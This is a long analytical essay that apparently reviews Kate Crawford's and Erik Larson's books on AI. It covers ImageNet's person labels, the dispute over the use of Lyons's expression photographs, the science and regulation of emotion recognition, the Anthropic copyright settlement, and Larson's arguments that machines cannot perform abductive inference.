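ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each noun, and Mechanical Turk workers threw out those that didn't fit. The finished dataset had 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories, 2,832 of them for people.

In *Excavating AI*, the 2019 essay that accompanied their Milan exhibition, Crawford and Paglen describe images from some of these categories. A woman in a bikini was labelled a "slattern", a child in sunglasses a "failure", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane a "snob". Assistant and associate professors had separate categories, though academic rank isn't visible in a face. Crawford and Paglen compare this kind of labelling with physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from appearance.

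To make the problem visible, Paglen's studio trained a program called ImageNet Roulette on only the person categories and let anyone upload a photograph to see its label. The program spread widely online in September 2019. It showed how a system trained on those labels could describe people, rather than what existing products were doing. Most research used the 1,000 categories of ImageNet's annual competition, and only three of those were for people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). But in 2020 Google researchers trained an influential image model on all 21,000 or so categories in the full collection.

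ImageNet's makers had already started a clean-up. Yang, Qinami and colleagues say in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) that they began the project in September 2018 and disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019, eight months before ImageNet Roulette became famous. Crawford writes only that their paper came out "shortly afterward", which makes it look like a response to ImageNet Roulette.

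In the clean-up, twelve graduate students first flagged 1,593 categories as offensive or sensitive, which contained 600,040 pictures. Yang and colleagues then asked Mechanical Turk workers how easily they could picture the remaining categories. Nobody can tell by looking that a person is a philanthropist, for instance, and the pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costumes that Bahamians seldom wear. Yang and colleagues concluded that only 158 of the 2,832 categories were both safe and visual.

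In a statement to The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removals but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues. Crawford repeats the doubt in her book, where she gives the figure of 1,593 and complains that deleting hateful words leaves the rest of the system alone, but she doesn't mention the second stage. In March 2021, a month before *Atlas of AI* appeared, ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 person categories, leaving 130, or fewer than one in twenty. Its makers had therefore largely accepted her point that a photograph can't tell you most things about a person.

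They also blurred faces in the competition pictures. This affected 562,000 people, according to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*, and programs trained on the blurred pictures recognised objects almost as well as those trained on the originals. So researchers had never needed the faces for most of their work with ImageNet. But nobody can take back the copies that laboratories had already downloaded. Crawford and Paglen make the same point about the ten million photographs of 100,000 people that Microsoft withdrew in 2019, and add that removing a dataset makes it harder for critics to examine.

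### The faces on the gallery wall

The best-documented complaint about Crawford's own conduct comes from Michael Lyons, a researcher at Ritsumeikan University in Japan. In 1996 he and two psychologists, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, asked ten Japanese women to photograph themselves posing six expressions and a neutral face. The women agreed to let their pictures be used for non-commercial scientific research. The exhibition *Training Humans* publicly displayed more than a hundred of the pictures in Milan without the knowledge of the women or Lyons's team.

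Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, reports that visitors and journalists photographed the display and spread the faces across social media. A second show took place at Maxim's restaurant in Paris, as part of a Prada fashion event. Getty Images offered for sale a photograph in which one of the women, by then a successful professional, was recognisable. She was shocked when Lyons told her, and it took him several days of emails and calls to get the picture taken down.

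Crawford told an interviewer that anyone who saw their own face in the exhibition could have it removed, and called this "a sense of agency that doesn't normally exist". Lyons replies that consent has to come beforehand. A woman in Japan can't object to an exhibition in Milan that she has never heard of. The Prada foundation argued that the show counted as non-commercial scientific research, but it sold tickets and a catalogue.

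Critics of secret or careless datasets need to show people what is in them, but they can do that without showing recognisable faces. Crawford and Paglen had obscured the faces in some of the ImageNet pictures in their own essay.

Lyons also says Crawford and Paglen got his research wrong. *Excavating AI* uses his pictures as its example of a training set and says they were meant to help machines recognise emotions. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) explains that his team made them to compare a mathematical model of vision with human judgement. Sixty women rated every picture for all six expressions, and the accompanying notes warn that no face shows one pure emotion. Other researchers later made the pictures a popular test for expression-recognition software. Crawford and Paglen were therefore wrong about why the pictures were made, though many later users probably did make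 the assumptions they criticise.

The journal *AI & Society* reprinted the essay in 2021. After Lyons complained, it published Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI*. The editor removed a figure because of "copyright and consent concerns" and also removed the sentence about the purpose of Lyons's pictures. Paglen replied publicly in two tweets. According to Lyons (2021), in *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist*, Paglen called him a harasser and a phrenologist and accused him of trying to shut down criticism of training data. Lyons says neither Paglen nor Crawford answered his objection about consent.

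### From New Guinea to the job interview

Emotion recognition combines Crawford's three steps. It starts with pictures of faces, sorts them into a few categories and presents the result as a measurement of what someone feels. Most of the categories come from the American psychologist Paul Ekman.

In the 1960s many anthropologists thought that facial expressions differed between cultures. Ekman, funded by the Pentagon's research agency, went to Papua New Guinea to test this on the Fore, a people who had seen few outsiders and little film. He and his colleague Wallace Friesen read each person a short story, such as one about a parent whose child has died, and asked which of two or three photographs of faces matched it. People mostly chose the expected face, though they had trouble telling fear from surprise. Ekman concluded that people everywhere recognise six basic expressions: happiness,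 sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. He accepted that cultures have their own rules about when to show them.

Critics object that choosing between two or three pictures makes agreement too easy. Someone who guesses will be right at least a third of the time, and can often find the answer by elimination. When researchers ask people to describe a face in their own words, agreement falls.

In 1978 Ekman and Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible movement of the face. For example, the corners of the mouth rise in unit 12, and the cheeks lift in unit 6. Coding a minute of film by hand could take an hour, so researchers had an obvious reason to automate the work.

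A typical program finds the face in an image, tracks points around the eyes, brows and mouth, and works out which muscles have moved. It then matches the combination to an emotion, so units 6 and 12 together become "happy". Anyone watching the film can check whether the cheeks went up, but checking the emotion is much harder because it requires knowing what the person felt. Many datasets avoid this problem by using posed faces, so the software learns from what Cugurullo, reviewing the book for the journal *Tecnoscienza*, calls "faked emotions". Companies such as Affectiva have also used recordings of spontaneous reactions, but the people labelling them, like the software, saw only the face.

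The first program trained on Lyons's pictures shows how such software can look better than it is. His collaborator Zhengyou Zhang thought it recognised expressions more accurately than people did. Lyons objected that the program had learned from the intended answers and from other pictures of the same women, while the human judges had neither advantage. In a later study, he and his colleagues matched the program's results with a simple statistical model, which did significantly worse on people whose faces it had not seen. In 2007 he warned publicly that sorting pictures of expressions was a different problem from recognising emotion.

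### Does a scowl mean anger?

The most thorough test of the theory is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), in which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues with differing views reviewed more than a thousand studies. They examined whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. They found that adults scowl about 30 per cent of the time when they are angry, which is more than chance but means that they usually do something else with their faces. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke.

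A hypothetical example shows why this matters to an employer. Suppose a worker is angry for 50 of every 1,000 minutes and scowls for 30 per cent of that time, or 15 minutes. Suppose she also scowls for a tenth of the other 950 minutes, or 95 minutes, perhaps while reading a spreadsheet. Software that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would be wrong for 95 of those 110 minutes, and better cameras wouldn't reduce the error.

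Lyons's pictures also suggest that culture matters. In a later study, 82 per cent of Japanese participants but 34 per cent of Americans saw anger in one of the angry faces. For one disgusted face, the figures were 66 and 18 per cent. Lyons chose these two pictures as illustrations, so they don't measure the average difference. His Japanese raters agreed with the intended expression for every happy pose but only a quarter of the fearful ones.

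Probably the best defence of universal expressions is a 2021 study in *Nature* by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues. They used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings, fireworks or sports. About 70 per cent of the pattern was the same across 12 regions. The method avoids posed faces and multiple-choice questions, and the result is hard to explain if expressions are purely local customs. However, the program's categories came from English-speaking raters in India, and the videos don't show what anyone felt. Cowen has since founded Hume AI, which sells software for measuring expression.

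The two findings are compatible. People across the world may smile more at weddings than at funerals, but one person's smile in a job interview is still weak evidence of her mood. Employers, schools and police want to judge individuals, so Barrett's review is the better guide for their purposes. Crawford relies heavily on that review, and it has held up.

### Withdrawals and a European ban

HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. In June 2022 Microsoft, Crawford's employer, said it would remove emotion recognition from its facial analysis service, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are. It kept the function in an app that describes their surroundings to blind people. It is useful for a blind person to be able to ask whether a friend is smiling, and they can easily check the answer.

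The European Union's AI Act goes further, banning AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites the technology's limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, all criteria that Barrett's team had applied. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

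The law covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices and ways of moving, so software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of her emails falls outside it. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions, so a system may warn a lorry driver who is falling asleep. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 allow a call centre to track its customers' emotions but not its staff's.

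Police and border authorities may also use emotion recognition, subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest. Crawford worries most about the state's use of these tools, which the law only regulates. Between 2007 and 2013, the US spent about $900 million on airport security officers trained to spot suspicious behaviour, partly from facial expressions, but Congress's auditors found no good evidence that the method worked.

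### Books, and the case against Anthropic

Since 2021, the main legal fight over training data has moved from faces to books. Larson writes in *After AI* that he is part of a class action against Anthropic, which he says "hoovered up" *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. He doesn't name the case, but it is almost certainly *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed in California in August 2024.

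Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on whether each practice was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

| What Anthropic did | Alsup's ruling |
|---|---|
| Trained its language models on books | Fair use |
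| Scanned printed books it had bought | Fair use |
| Downloaded pirated books to build a permanent library | Not fair use |

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well will lead to competing books. The authors had not claimed that Claude, Anthropic's model, reproduced their work for its users, so he didn't decide that question.

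The piracy claim was due to go to trial, but Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. It pays roughly $3,000 before legal fees for each of about 480,000 books, and the author and publisher often share that payment. Anthropic also had to destroy its pirated files. The settlement covers only past conduct and doesn't license future training.

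Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled on fair use, in Meta's favor, but only because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

These cases give Crawford less support than the size of the payment suggests. On Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic's mistake was to take pirated copies, and it could have bought and scanned one second-hand copy of Larson's book without asking or paying him. Copyright also does little for the people pictured in ImageNet, because the photographer usually owns the rights. Privacy law is more useful to them. Illinois requires a company to get written consent before it records the geometry of someone's face, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under that law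 in 2021.

The Anthropic settlement also left out most of the people whose writing trains language models, including those who wrote blogs, reviews or forum posts. It covered only books that had an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent and had been registered with the US Copyright Office in time.

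## Why does Larson say computers cannot think the way we do?

Larson thinks that language models, which are trained on past text, lack the kind of inference people use to work out why something happened. He would still think so if Anthropic had paid for every book it copied, because his objection doesn't depend on copyright. The subtitle of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*, sounds like a claim that computers never will. The book argues for a weaker claim, though Larson doesn't always keep to it.

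### What Larson denies

The "myth" in Larson's title is the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. He also thinks current methods will not lead to it. In the book he leaves open whether human-level AI is possible at all, but in interviews he has been inconsistent on this question.

Shortly before his book was published, Larson called his conclusion "disjunctive" in Academic Influence's *What the Future Holds for Artificial Intelligence*: either researchers must wait for something like a miracle, or human-level AI is impossible. He admitted he knew of no proof that it is impossible. His private opinion, which he said went beyond the book, was that a computer is an artifact like a toaster and will never be a person. But in an interview after the summer of 2022, FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, he said "I don't mean to say that it's impossible", reasoning that nature has produced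 general intelligence, so people should eventually be able to do the same.

Reviewers have understandably interpreted his position differently. Law & Liberty's reviewer took Larson to argue that computers "simply cannot think the way we do". The Independent Institute's reviewer pointed out that Larson never shows this, and suggested that "Don't" would suit the subtitle better than "Can't".

Larson also argues against predicting when human-level AI will arrive, using an argument of Karl Popper's that he takes from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue*. To predict the wheel a year before its invention, you would have to say what a wheel is, and then you would already have invented it. Larson told the podcaster Moritz in *The Myth of AI with Erik J Larson* that either we know how general intelligence works or we don't, so it is pointless to say it will arrive in twenty or thirty years.

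The wheel argument works better against people who claim to know what the invention will be than against those who only estimate the odds of it. In the spring of 2020, for example, a forecaster could sensibly estimate the chance of a Covid vaccine within two years without knowing which design would succeed. The argument also weakens Larson's own case, because if nobody can foresee inventions, nobody can be sure that the missing one won't be a modest change to existing methods.

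### Turing's error and Good's

Larson traces the myth to Alan Turing, who in his view understood something about the mind early on and later dropped it. In Mind Matters' *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation* (2021), he says that Turing once distinguished insight from ingenuity in mathematics. A mathematician uses insight to judge which parts of a system are worth thinking about, and ingenuity to carry out the proof. Turing made the distinction in his 1938 doctoral dissertation, where he called insight "intuition". Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Mathematicians can add new axioms, but no mechanical rule picks out all the right ones, and Turing thought that choosing them required intuition.

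Turing no longer made the distinction by 1950, when he proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Larson concludes that Turing had come to see intelligence as only problem-solving. He calls this the intelligence error and thinks the whole field inherited it. He finds it again in Stuart Russell, who defines intelligence as the efficient pursuit of objectives. Larson jokes that this definition covers everything from Einstein's work on relativity to a daisy turning towards the sun.

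Some evidence supports this reading. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. But his 1950 paper doesn't define intelligence as problem-solving, or as anything else, because he thought the question too vague to answer directly. He also suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, which is quite different from writing down the solution to every problem. Larson doesn't define intelligence either, as the reviewer for The Wire Science complained. He still accepts Turing's test, or at least a demanding version of it, so a machine that passed would count against his argument whatever its makers believed about intelligence.

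I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the second error. In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1966), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

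Larson objects that a machine would need to contain the blueprint for an improved successor in order to build it, and that a machine with that knowledge would already be the better one. He asked how Moritz would make a more intelligent copy of himself. Larson credits the blueprint argument to the mathematician John von Neumann, but von Neumann described it as a natural assumption and argued against it. In lectures in 1949, von Neumann proposed a threshold of complexity below which machines can build only simpler machines and above which they can build more complex ones.

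A designer can start without a complete blueprint if she has a way to produce variations and a way to tell which are better. AlphaGo's programmers could not have beaten the world's best Go players themselves, and they didn't have to write down how to do it. Larson allows for improvement by pure chance, but evolution also involves selection, which keeps what works.

This reply leaves two weaknesses in Good's argument. The first is that general intelligence, unlike winning at Go, isn't easy to measure, so a machine might have trouble recognising a better successor. The second, which is enough for Larson's purposes, is that Good assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists, so his argument can't show that anyone will build the first one.

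### One wet street, three inferences

Larson defines inference as working out what to conclude from what you know and what you observe. A wet street, his example from the FARSIGHT interview, can illustrate all three kinds of inference.

| Inference | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rain always wets the street, and it is raining | The street is wet |
| Induction | The street got wet on every rainy day so far | Rain always wets the street |
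| Abduction | The street is wet, and rain would explain it | Perhaps it has rained |

The induction that rain will wet the street could fail if the council puts a roof over it. Concluding from a wet street that it has rained is an abduction, which could be wrong because a water main may have burst.

Peirce gave abduction this form in 1903:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
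3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

As a deduction, this reasoning would be a mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent. Peirce knew that, and claimed only that it gives us reason to suspect that A is true. He expected people to follow up with the other two kinds of inference, by deducing what else would be true if A were and then checking those predictions against experience.

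Larson's examples of abduction include both scientific discoveries and everyday acts. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' motion when an elaborate Earth-centred model already fit most of the data, and strong evidence for his view came only later. In Edgar Allan Poe's "The Murders in the Rue Morgue", the detective Dupin guesses that the killer is an orangutan from the savagery of a double killing, the valuables left untouched and a voice in a language no witness can identify. Larson thinks we also abduce when we follow a conversation or walk to the shops. According to a review in The New Atlantis, *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, he also follows Peirce, for whom just seeing an azalea as an azalea is a guess from raw sensation.

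### What is wrong with rules and examples

Larson argues that deduction fails as a model of thought because it never takes us beyond what the premises already contain. That is true in logic but a little misleading in practice. Fermat's last theorem followed from axioms that mathematicians had accepted for decades before anybody could prove it, and they learned something new from the proof. Larson's complaint that deduction ignores relevance is much better. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the example of a man who takes his wife's birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so it follows that he won't, but the pills have nothing to do with it.

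A rule-based machine has the same trouble on a large scale. In his New Atlantis review, William Hasselberger lists things he knows about the coffee mug beside his laptop. It will break if he drops it from the window, it weighs less than Saturn, and it played no part in the French Revolution. When a gust of wind lifts his papers, all that matters is that the mug can hold them down. A programmer could write a rule about paperweights, but the machine would also need a second rule for when to apply the first, and probably a third for when to apply the second. Larson, who had seen the problem at Cycorp, told FARSIGHT that this quickly becomes intractable.

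Conclusions in ordinary deductive logic are also permanent. If a program has deduced that the butler did it, new testimony can add conclusions but can't remove that one. Logicians designed systems that let a program withdraw conclusions, and many AI researchers were enthusiastic about them in the 1990s. Larson says these systems needed too much computation and never got much beyond textbook examples.

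Induction avoids hand-written rules, but it relies on past examples. Larson illustrates the problem with the old example of swans. Someone who has seen a thousand white swans in England concludes that all swans are white, and a single black swan in Australia proves him wrong. A film recommendation system has the same weakness, because its records of what you liked can't show how you would react to a film unlike any of them. Larson also mentions a driving system that tried to go under a school bus because it had classified the bus as an overpass. Collecting more examples reduces such mistakes, but there will always be situations on the road that nobody has recorded.

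Larson makes induction sound too much like counting. A program that tells cats from dogs can handle new photographs, so newness alone can't be the obstacle. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch argues that neural networks use a more powerful kind of induction, which compares cases to find which differences in circumstances change the result. A system that learns this way can deal with new combinations of familiar things. Larson's criticism applies best when the thing itself is unfamiliar or the right answer is the unusual one.

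### Why not combine the two?

IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, mixed hand-written rules with statistics. Larson thinks such hybrids are useful but can't produce abduction. In TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, he says the three kinds of inference are "formally distinct", so none reduces to another and no two combine to make the third. He has also said that theorems prove this, but he didn't name them.

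In the wet street example, deduction goes from a rule (rain wets streets) and a case (it rained) to a result (the street is wet). Abduction goes from the result and the rule back to the case, and it can't be certain because other things can also wet a street. Induction alone gives us the rule, but we can't tell from that rule whether rain wet the street this morning.

Not all philosophers divide inference this way. Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that induction is a special case of inference to the best explanation. We infer that all swans are white because that would best explain why we have seen only white ones. If he is right, a machine capable of real induction would already be doing some abduction. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of research on language models and hypotheses, considers Harman's view too simple.

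Even if Larson is right that deduction, induction and abduction are distinct, it doesn't follow that a machine limited to one kind of operation can't carry out another kind of inference. Each step a computer chip takes follows from the last as strictly as a step in a deduction. Induction doesn't reduce to deduction, yet the same chip can run a program that learns from examples. If irreducibility ruled out abduction by computer, it would also rule out machine learning.

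Larson could answer that engineers know a procedure for induction, adjusting the numbers until the errors shrink, but know of none for abduction. That is fair, but it rests on what engineers know rather than on logic. In a passage that The Critic's *The limits of logic* (2022) quotes, he calls it "a profound mistake" to hope that abduction will appear once deduction and induction are combined on a large enough scale. When FARSIGHT asked him whether intelligence might emerge from sufficient complexity, he said he had no strong scientific position.

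### Councilmen, raincoats and groceries

Larson draws his main evidence from language, partly because it was his speciality. In 1960 the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that a computer would struggle with "The box is in the pen". The grammar doesn't show which kind of pen is meant, but a reader knows it must be a child's playpen because boxes don't fit inside writing pens.

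The best-known puzzles of this type are Winograd schemas, which take their name from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* (2021) gives his original example, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". Here "they" means the councilmen. If we change "feared" to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. To get both right, a reader has to know something about councils and protests, and choose the meaning that makes sense of the refusal. Larson regards this as abduction, because the reader is looking for an explanation. The computer scientist Hector Levesque turned such sentences into a formal test, and the best program at a 2016 competition got 58 per cent right.

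William Dembski, a mathematician best known for defending intelligent design, wrote in his review of Larson's book that machines still did no better than chance on Winograd schemas. This was out of date, because in 2019 researchers had reported that a language model scored about 90 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences. They suspected that the model was using accidental cues in the wording, and built a larger and harder set, on which it did worse. Even so, by 2021 Winograd schemas were a risky example of what computers cannot do.

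They are also a limited test of abduction, since each sentence supplies both possible answers. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", an example Hasselberger borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland, "it" is either the raincoat or the bathtub, and nobody has to think of a third possibility.

In one of his chapters on language, Larson analyses a story about a man buying groceries to show the different kinds of inference readers use. The Independent Institute's reviewer thought this chapter perhaps the best in the book. In a similar story, invented here as an illustration, a man puts a carton of milk in his basket, joins the queue, pats his pockets, puts the milk back and hurries out. Most readers conclude that he has forgotten his wallet, though the story never mentions one. We can deduce that he can't buy the milk if he can't pay. By induction from other shoppers,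 who usually buy something once they join the queue, we would wrongly expect him to do the same. To understand why he leaves, we have to come up with a hypothesis about him in particular.

Larson thinks conversation is full of such guesses. He told Mind Matters in 2021 that a machine could not simply have "ingested a million prior conversations to figure out what to say next". This prediction is one of his more useful statements because engineers could test it.

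### From "nobody knows how" to "computers can't"

The Independent Institute's reviewer reduces Larson's argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human-level intelligence requires abductive inference.
2. No one knows how to program abductive inference.
3. Therefore, computers don't have human-level intelligence.

Even this modest conclusion needs another premise, that computers can do only what somebody knows how to program. That was nearly true of Cyc, but it is doubtful for machine learning. Programs learned to recognise cats in photographs even though nobody knew how to write rules that would work for any photograph.

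To establish that computers can't think the way we do, Larson would need to show that nobody could ever find a way to make them do so, and he doesn't try. His claim that existing methods are a dead end is weaker, but it still requires the premise that no extension of those methods will produce abduction. He supports this premise mainly by arguing that deduction, induction and abduction can't be reduced to one another.

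The gap in Larson's argument is easiest to see in a sentence Coyne quotes in *Learn to talk to your AI*. Larson writes that we need a theory of abduction, and that because we lack one, "we are not on a path to artificial general intelligence". But people have often built things before they had a theory of them. Steam engines worked for a century before physicists understood heat. Evolution, which Larson cites as proof that general intelligence is possible, produced creatures that abduce without any theory. The lack of a theory is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of success, but it does little to justify Larson's confidence that current work will fail.

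The first premise has a different problem. Larson calls abduction the inference "at the center of all intelligence", and the Independent Institute's reviewer suspects that he uses it as a catch-all. If recognizing an azalea counts as abduction, the second premise is false, because phone apps can do it. If only leaps like Copernicus's count, nobody may know how to program them, but most people get through life without making one, so human-level intelligence doesn't require abduction. Larson needs a definition that includes the man with no wallet but excludes recognizing an azalea.

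### Choosing an explanation and thinking of one

Part of the confusion comes from using "abduction" for two different steps in reasoning. Someone who sees a wet street has to think of possible causes and then decide which is most likely. Peirce was mainly interested in the first step. "Inference to the best explanation", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as another name for abduction, fits the second better.

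Computers can do the second job with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each cause by the probability that it would produce the evidence. Suppose that out of 1,000 mornings, rain wets the street on 300, a cleaning truck on 50 and a burst pipe on 10. Nothing else wets it, and no two of these happen on the same morning. One morning you find the street wet but the pavement beside it dry. Rain leaves the pavement dry only 1 per cent of the time, the truck 80 per cent and the pipe 50 per cent.

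| Cause | Mornings with a wet street | Probability | Mornings when the pavement is also dry | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 300 | 83% | 3 | 6% |
| Cleaning truck | 50 | 14% | 40 | 83% |
| Burst pipe | 10 | 3% | 5 | 10% |

If we know only that the street is wet, rain is the best guess. Once we also know that the pavement is dry, 48 possible mornings remain, and the truck accounts for 40 of them. A very short program could do this calculation. TechTalks introduces abduction with the same kind of reasoning, in which a person rejects rain because the pavement is dry and then notices a tanker parked down the road.

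In his book, Larson calls networks built on Bayes' rule "abduction in name only", and he told TechTalks that they are variants of induction. In this example, a person had to write the three causes into the table. If a film crew had hosed down the street for a night scene, the program would still give the truck a probability of 83 per cent. More evidence could not lead it to the right answer, because a cause that isn't in the table has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

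Peirce's schema has the same gap. Its second line already contains the hypothesis A, so the schema shows when a guess is worth pursuing but not how anyone came to make it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed this out in 1958.

A computer can produce hypotheses if speed doesn't matter. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a method that considers every explanation that can be written as a computer program and gives more weight to the shorter ones. But the method has too many candidates to check quickly. There are about 1.3 million trillion trillion strings of 100 binary digits, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Larson's best point is therefore that people can narrow the field. They guess "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities", as he puts it, and usually come up with a few sensible candidates in seconds.

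Dembski takes this further than Larson, arguing in a Mind Matters article that computers will probably never perform abduction, because any set of facts fits many explanations. But the same is true when a person considers the facts, so he would still have to show that people narrow down the explanations in a way no machine could copy.

Larson also exaggerates when he writes of abduction that "no one is working on it — at all". Researchers developed abductive logic programming in the 1980s and 1990s, and a 1994 book edited by John and Susan Josephson describes programs that worked out which antibodies would explain a patient's blood tests. Larson dismisses the logic programs as deduction in another form. The antibody programs chose from a list of known antibodies, so they don't answer his question about where new hypotheses come from.

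### Could a machine learn to guess?

Peirce marvelled that physicists find roughly the right hypothesis after a dozen guesses at most, when trillions are possible. He thought people must have a natural instinct for guessing well. If evolution gave us that instinct and experience sharpens it, then our guesses also depend on the past. A plumber thinks of a burst pipe sooner than most people because she has seen so many.

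Training a system by induction might therefore teach it to abduce. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective novel that ends with the words "the murderer is". To predict the next word reliably in novels it has never seen, a model would have to work out who did it. The training rewards only good predictions, but the model could learn a method of finding explanations in order to make them. It could also learn a shortcut, such as picking the least suspicious character, and the training method alone doesn't determine which it learns.

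Larson told TechTalks that, for a machine that learns from data, the inferences "have to be in the data, so to speak". In one sense they are, because millions of people have explained in books and on websites why things happened. Someone can guess that a film crew made a street wet without any new concept, using two familiar facts, that film crews exist and that they sometimes hose down roads, and the ability to see that these facts fit the case.

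Although Hasselberger is more sceptical about AI than Larson is, he makes a similar point in *The New Atlantis*. Solving a mystery or reading an ambiguous sentence still has a well-defined goal, he argues, so engineers could imagine training a program to do it. He thinks Larson chose the wrong ability to set minds apart from computers. In his view, computers lack any stake in the world, and following *Othello* takes some acquaintance with love, jealousy and grief. That may be so, but it is a different argument from Larson's, and making it means giving up the claim that abduction is beyond machine learning.

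New ideas are the hardest case for machines. Gradient Flow's *What Comes After Language Models* describes a paper by the AI researcher Tom Zahavy, who thinks machines still mostly lack the abductive "jump". His main example is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity predicted so well that a system designed only to reduce prediction errors would have gained little by replacing it.

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. In 1859 he tried to explain a small error in the predicted orbit of Mercury the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Both guesses had the same form and drew on the same experience, but Vulcan doesn't exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 by changing the theory of gravity instead. Hardly any human would meet a standard for human-level AI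 that required matching Einstein, while matching Le Verrier would require an AI to combine known ideas well and check the results.

Developers now train language models partly by trial and error, rewarding answers that pass a check, and not only on past examples. Finding out whether such models abduce will take experiments. A model that names Poe's orangutan may only be repeating the story from its training data, so a fair test needs mysteries that nobody had published when the training ended. As late as July 2026, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) described language models' capacity for abduction as "poorly understood" in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*.

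## Has AI progress since 2021 refuted Larson?

Larson wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* when GPT-3 was new. Besides denying that human-level AI is inevitable, he made claims about machines that later systems could prove wrong. Four of them are definite enough to check:

- Systems built on induction will stay narrow.
- They will fail at language that takes common sense to understand.
- They cannot form good hypotheses to explain what they observe.
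- Nobody knows a path to human-level AI.

Larson has more or less admitted that he was wrong about language. The evidence is mixed on his claim about hypotheses, which matters most because the middle of his book depends on it.

### How narrow are today's systems?

In 2021 most AI systems did one job. AlphaGo played Go, and Amazon's hiring program rated résumés. In a passage that TechTalks quotes, Larson called successes like these "picking the low-hanging fruit" and denied that they were steps towards common sense. In a summary that Mind Matters reprinted in 2023, his publisher conceded only that inductive AI would "continue to improve at narrow tasks".

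People now use a single language model for almost anything they can put into text. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), thinks this means that artificial general intelligence is already here. Sloan points out that landmarks such as AlphaGo each had one purpose, whereas with language models "generality has been achieved". But his standard is looser than Larson's, because a system can be useful for thousands of tasks and still lack some ability that nearly every adult has.

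Larson named one such ability in a 2023 post excerpted in Mind Matters' *Mythic AI is Dangerous*. He called ChatGPT "certainly impressive" but said that such systems are "confined to the cyber world" and can't drive a car. The cyber world includes most office work, so this is a very different complaint from the one about Go. Waymo has sold driverless taxi rides in Phoenix since 2020, which is evidence against Larson's claim about cars. But Waymo's software only drives, so it isn't evidence against his claim that AI is narrow.

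As late as May 2025, Mind Matters' *The Fiction of Generalizable AI* put progress towards real generalization at "nil". There was some evidence for this. In the same month Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored 3 per cent on their visual puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Eighteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

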